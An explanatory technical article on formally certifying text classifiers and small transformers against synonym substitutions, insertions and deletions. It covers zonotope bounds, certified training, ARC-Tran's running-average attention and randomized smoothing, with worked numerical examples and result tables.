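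Rotating a box can make it much smaller. Suppose three variations of a text have the embeddings $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$. The smallest upright box containing them is a square of area 4, which includes the distant corner $(0,2)$. A rotated box can shrink to the line segment through the points. A zonotope represents that segment exactly with one noise symbol, as $(1,1)+(1,1)\varepsilon$.

Casadio and colleagues found in experiments that the regions built from text were more verifiable and more generalizable than balls. After comparing volumes, they attributed the improvement partly to the regions' better size and partly to their better shape. Training also helped most when the adversarial points came from inside these regions instead of inside balls.

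The classifiers in these experiments are feed-forward networks with about 10,000 parameters. A pre-trained encoder turns each sentence into a single vector, which the classifier takes as input. The verifier analyzes only the classifier, so its proof covers a new paraphrase only if the encoder maps that paraphrase into a verified region.

The encoder can also place a sentence with a different meaning inside the region. In one test case, a user says they like chatting to a human and asks whether the chatbot is one. A language model rephrased this as a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation, which no longer asks about the chatbot's identity. If both sentences fall into one region, a proof that the classifier gives them the same label also proves that it mislabels one of them. Casadio and colleagues recommend reporting how often this happens alongside the verified share, and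 they use human ratings and similarity scores to filter out bad rephrasings.

### Enclosing the synonyms of every word

DeepT's experiments include a region built from words. Bonaert and colleagues let a synonym replace each word and try to prove that no combination of replacements changes the prediction. (The survey by Casadio and colleagues lists DeepT only under ball-shaped perturbations.)

The number of combinations grows quickly. If ten words each have four options, the original and three synonyms, there are

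$$4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$$

sentences. A graphics card that classified 10,000 of them per second would finish in under two minutes. For twenty such words, there are about 1.1 trillion sentences, and the same card would need three and a half years.

A zonotope verifier can cover them all at once. Let $C_i$ be the set of embeddings of the options at position $i$. For each coordinate $k$, the verifier finds the smallest and largest value among the options and introduces one noise symbol:

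$$x^{(i)}_k=\frac{l_{ik}+u_{ik}}2+\frac{u_{ik}-l_{ik}}2\,\varepsilon_{ik},\qquad l_{ik}=\min_{x\in C_i}x_k,\quad u_{ik}=\max_{x\in C_i}x_k.$$

This gives one box per position. The symbols at different positions are independent, so the whole region is the product of the boxes and contains every combination of synonyms. One successful pass through the network then proves that the prediction is the same for all 1,048,576 sentences.

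The box encloses the allowed words much more tightly than a ball that reaches the same synonym. If a word has one synonym and the largest difference between their embeddings in any coordinate is $\delta$, an $\ell_\infty$ ball centered on the word needs radius $\delta$, so it is $2\delta$ wide in every coordinate. The box is at most $\delta$ wide, and narrower in coordinates where the two words differ less. It still contains many vectors that are not the embedding of any word, because it includes vectors that combine the first coordinate of one option with the second coordinate of another.

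Bonaert and colleagues write that DeepT was the first method to certify transformers against synonym attacks on long sequences in which every word can change. They call its success rate high and report that checking the sentences one by one would take 100 to 1,000 times as long.

That ratio depends heavily on the choice of sentences. Each additional word with four options makes enumeration take four times as long, while the verifier's time grows only polynomially with sentence length. The verifier's time does not depend on the number of options per word, since a box around forty options needs as many symbols as a box around four. For a sentence with only 1,024 combinations, enumeration takes a fraction of a second and gives an exact answer.

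Linear bounds can avoid the box altogether. They end in a linear function of the embeddings, and the minimum of such a function over all combinations splits into one minimum per position:

$$\min_{x^{(i)}\in C_i}\Big(\sum_i a^{(i)}\cdot x^{(i)}+b\Big)=\sum_i\min_{x\in C_i}a^{(i)}\cdot x+b.$$

Minimizing a linear function over the listed embeddings takes 40 dot products for ten words with four options each. If a word's options are $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and the coefficients are $(1,-1)$, the minimum over the options is 0, while the minimum over the smallest box containing them is $-1$. A linear function reaches its minimum over a convex hull at one of the listed points, so this calculation also bounds the function over the hull without constructing it. The library of Xu and colleagues handles synonym lists in a similar way and therefore starts from a tighter region than the box. The errors inside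 the network remain, and a zonotope may be the better choice for those.

Whatever the method, the value of the certificate depends on the quality of the list of synonyms. Casadio and colleagues point out that replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another. A list that ignores context will also include replacements that make no sense in the sentence. The certificate must then cover replacements that no reader would accept, and the proof may fail because of one of them.

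### Why the network has to be trained for the proof

In ordinary deep networks, certified radii are already very small when only one word varies, and the proof is much harder when every word does. There is therefore little reason to expect a proof for a whole sentence, with a box around each word's synonyms, unless training has made the network easier to verify.

Certified training does this by putting the verifier's bounds into the training loss. A common version uses intervals:

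$$\text{loss}=\kappa\,\ell\big(f(x),c\big)+(1-\kappa)\,\ell\big(\hat z,c\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, and $\hat z$ is a pessimistic set of logits that combines the lower bound for the correct class with the upper bounds for the others. Training usually starts with a tiny region and enlarges it gradually, because an untrained network's bounds over a large region are too loose to guide training.

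Intervals work poorly for verifying an ordinary transformer, but they can work well here because training adapts the network to them. Suppose two neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ both equal the input $x$, which lies in $[-0.1,0.1]$. Then $3h_1-2h_2$ and $h_1$ are the same function, but interval arithmetic gives $[-0.5,0.5]$ for the first and $[-0.1,0.1]$ for the second. Ordinary training does not favor either version, but the pessimistic term in the loss favors the one without cancellation. The resulting network may be far easier to certify without being any more robust.

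Training with interval bounds in the loss can reduce accuracy, because it also penalizes useful functions whose interval bounds are loose. Xu and colleagues' linear bounds can replace the intervals. They are tighter, so they restrict the network less, but each training step requires more computation.

Casadio and colleagues list five methods from 2019 to 2023 that train text classifiers with interval bounds. The methods cover substituted or deleted words and, in one case, replaced characters. The networks are convolutional, recurrent or simple attention models with about 100,000 parameters each. The 2023 method also trains the embeddings so that a word's synonyms span a smaller interval.

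### Moving the words closer together

*Language Models That Walk the Talk* goes further in reshaping the embeddings. Chen, Ladner and colleagues train the embedding table on pairs of words before training the transformer. For two words at Euclidean distance $d$, the loss is $\alpha d$ if the words should count as equivalent and $\max(0,m-d)$ if they should not. This loss pulls equivalent words together and pushes the others toward a distance of at least $m$. They then keep the table fixed while training the transformer on its task.

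The verifier perturbs the embeddings of all words in a sentence at once in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and searches for the largest radius it can certify. If this radius is at least the greatest distance between any word and its synonyms, no combination of synonym replacements can change the prediction.

Chen, Ladner and colleagues tested this on two tasks with 50 sentences each. The first uses census records rewritten as sentences to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the certificate covers swaps of gendered words. The second detects toxic comments, and the certificate covers swaps of toxic terms.

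| Task | Transformer blocks | Accuracy | Sentences certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 8 | 88% | 45 of 50 |
| Salary | 10 | 88% | 6 of 50 |
| Toxicity | 3 | 95% | 25 of 50 |

Certifying an eight-block model with every word perturbed is a smaller advance on the single-word results for six layers than it appears, because the required radius is tiny. It is 0.0003 for the gendered words, which training has placed very close together. The toxic terms in the paper's examples are 0.0024 to 0.0041 apart, roughly ten times as far, which may be why the share is lower even with three blocks.

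The drop from 45 sentences to 6 with two more blocks could mean that the deeper model is less fair or that its bounds are looser. Chen, Ladner and colleagues count both cases as failures.

The experiments define equivalent words as the 50 nearest neighbors of a term in the trained embedding space, which makes the definition partly circular. The neighbors of the toxic terms include word fragments and unrelated insults, so a person would have to check which replacements the certificate covers. The paper also suggests that a certified model would withstand deliberate misspellings. That holds only if the misspelled word is a single token whose embedding lies within the certified ball. A tokenizer often splits an unfamiliar spelling into several tokens, which changes the sentence's length.

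### Insertions, deletions and other changes of length

*Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) covers edits that change the length of a sentence by describing the allowed edits as small programs. Each program specifies which words it matches and what may replace them, and the user sets how often it may apply. The paper's method, ARC, certifies LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that read a sentence word by word and carry a hidden state forward.

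ARC can avoid enumerating the sentences because an LSTM's next state depends only on its current state and the next word. For each position in the original sentence and each combination of edit counts so far, ARC keeps one interval around all the hidden states that can occur. Suppose each word in a 20-word sentence has one synonym, and up to two substitutions and two duplications are allowed, all on different words. There are 36,711 possible sentences but only nine combinations of edit counts, so about 180 intervals are enough.

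In *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, the same three researchers extended ARC to decoder-only transformers such as GPT models, in which each word attends only to itself and earlier words. Their extension, ARC-Tran, has to handle two problems that do not arise with LSTMs.

Transformers add a position vector to each word's embedding. If a user deletes "to" from "to the", the word "the" moves from position 2 to position 1, so its input must change from $t_2+p_2$ to $t_2+p_1$, where $t$ is the word's vector and $p$ is the position's. ARC-Tran keeps the two vectors separate and represents the original word $j$ at its new position $i$ as $e_{i,j}=t_j+p_i$.

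Attention is harder because it depends on all the previous words. Storing an interval for each of them would take more memory and lose the count of how many edits have occurred. For example, suppose the sentence is "A B", the words' respective synonyms are "a" and "b", and only one substitution is allowed. An interval containing "A" and "a" at the first position and another containing "B" and "b" at the second together also allow "a b", which has two substitutions.

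ARC-Tran solves this by computing attention as a running average. Let $s_i$ be the score between the last word's query and key $i$, $v_i$ the value and $\sigma$ the logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Starting with $f_1=v_1$ and $g_1=s_1$, the updates are

$$f_i=v_i\,\sigma(s_i-g_{i-1})+f_{i-1}\,\sigma(g_{i-1}-s_i),$$

$$g_i=\log(e^{g_{i-1}}+e^{s_i}).$$

The number $g_i$ is the logarithm of the softmax denominator up to word $i$, and $f_i$ is the attention output up to that word. For example, if the scores are $0$, $\ln2$ and $0$ and the values are 10, 4 and 0, then the exponentials are 1, 2 and 1, and attention returns $(10+8+0)/4=4.5$. The running average $f_i$ starts at $f_1=10$. The second word has weight $2/3$, which gives $f_2=6$, and the third has weight $1/4$, which gives $f_3=4.5$.

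Each step now needs only the previous state, as in an LSTM. The two weights in the update for $f_i$ add up to 1, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent. If $v_i$ and $f_{i-1}$ are both exactly 10 and each weight ranges over $[0.2,0.8]$, it gives $[4,16]$. ARC-Tran rewrites the update as $f_{i-1}+(v_i-f_{i-1})\,\sigma(s_i-g_{i-1})$, which gives exactly 10. It also computes the corresponding form that starts from $v_i$ and keeps the intersection of the two ranges.

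These two forms sometimes give looser bounds than the original. If $f_{i-1}$ lies in $[9,11]$, $v_i$ in $[0,1]$ and the weight on $v_i$ in $[0.2,0.4]$, their intervals intersect in $[4.8,9.4]$, while the original form gives $[5.4,9.2]$. Intersecting all three would be sound and require little extra work. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni suggest replacing the intervals with DeepT's zonotopes, which could track the relation between the weights.

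The ARC-Tran evaluation uses sentiment classification on SST2 and allows up to two duplicated words and two synonym substitutions. These limits leave few enough altered sentences to check every one, so the table can compare the models' actual robustness with the robustness ARC-Tran can prove. HotFlip is an attack that supplies adversarial training examples.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct on every variation | Certified |
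|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.90% | 63.32% | 9.06% |
| Random variations added | 80.51% | 67.33% | 8.95% |
| HotFlip examples added | 79.79% | 71.22% | 14.22% |
| Certified training | 79.19% | 72.71% | 64.80% |

The normally trained network is correct on every variation for 63% of the test sentences, but the verifier can prove this for only 9%. Certified training raises the first figure by 9 points and the second by 56, so most of its benefit comes from making the network easier to verify. It lowers accuracy by 0.7 points. HotFlip training makes the network almost as robust as certified training does, but the verifier can't prove most of that robustness.

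The model has one layer, two attention heads and no layer normalization. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni call the results preliminary and did not test deletions. The running average also does not use the parallel matrix multiplications that make transformers fast on graphics cards. Extending it to a second layer would be difficult, because the keys and values there depend on all the earlier words.

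### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify larger models, but with a weaker guarantee. It builds a new classifier that runs the original on many random variations of the input and returns the most frequent answer. The proof depends only on the frequencies of the answers, so it applies to a network of any depth or architecture.

Masking words gives a simple example. Suppose the smoothed classifier shows the original network a random $k$ of the $n$ words and hides the rest, and the network answers $c$ with probability $p$. If an attacker replaces $r$ words, the network still sees exactly the same input whenever all the replaced words are hidden. The probability of answering $c$ on the altered sentence is therefore at least

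$$p-\left(1-\frac{\binom{n-r}{k}}{\binom nk}\right).$$

If this is above one half, the smoothed prediction cannot change, whatever the replacements are. No list of synonyms is necessary.

The verifier estimates $p$ by sampling. If 4,900 of 5,000 samples give the same answer $c$, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 99.9% confidence that $p$ is at least 0.953. For a 20-word sentence with two words visible, this bound certifies up to five arbitrary replacements. With five words visible it certifies two, and with ten it certifies none. A strong guarantee therefore requires a network that can classify a sentence from a few of its words. Smoothing with synonyms hides less of the meaning, but the certificate then covers only replacements from the chosen lists.

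Unlike DeepT's guarantee, this one covers only the smoothed classifier, so the original network has no certificate when used on its own. The guarantee can also be wrong if the sampling is unlucky. Casadio and colleagues give 0.01% as a typical probability of error for probabilistic verifiers, but the smoothing methods for text in their survey use settings from 0.1% to 5%. At 5%, up to 50 of 1,000 attempted certificates could be false on average. The survey lists sample sizes from 5,000 to 30,050, which make certification slow, although each sample takes only an ordinary run of the network.

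In return, smoothing works on much larger models than deterministic verifiers can handle. In the same survey, most of the smoothed models are transformers with about 100 million parameters, and one from 2023 has about a billion. The transformers in *DeepT* and in the work of Shi and colleagues have about a million. Chen, Ladner and colleagues still excluded BERT, which has roughly 110 million parameters, because they considered it intractable to verify deterministically.

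### What a certificate for generated text would have to cover

Each of these certificates covers a single classification. ARC-Tran's model has the architecture of a text generator, but it passes its final state to a small classifier. A text generator instead selects one token at a time and adds each to its input.

The closest extension would be to prove that the whole output stays the same. Suppose the generator always picks the most likely token and its original output is $y_1,\dots,y_T$. The verifier would have to prove, for every prompt in the region and every step $t$, that $y_t$ has the largest logit after $y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}$. If it succeeds, every prompt in the region produces the original output. For 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, the verifier must prove that about 3.2 million logit differences are positive, and a single step where two near-synonyms have almost equal logits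 is enough to make the proof fail.

Most users would accept a slightly different wording, so a certificate that every possible output belongs to a set of acceptable texts would be more useful. But someone must define that set precisely, and the verifier must follow every continuation it cannot rule out. With two possible tokens at each of ten steps, there are 1,024 texts.

If the generator samples its tokens at random, the certificate has to bound probabilities. Suppose a change to the prompt can shift the probability of any set of next tokens by at most one percentage point at each step. Over 100 tokens, the probability of a harmful text could shift by up to $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63 percentage points. The certificate would also have to specify the sampling rule and the maximum length, since both affect this calculation.

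Casadio and colleagues studied a chatbot dataset of 6,800 queries, some of which ask whether the user is talking to a robot. A verifier can certify the classifier that recognizes this question, and the program can then return a fixed, truthful answer, so no one would have to verify the generator. The certificate would still depend on how well the verified regions cover the ways people ask the question.
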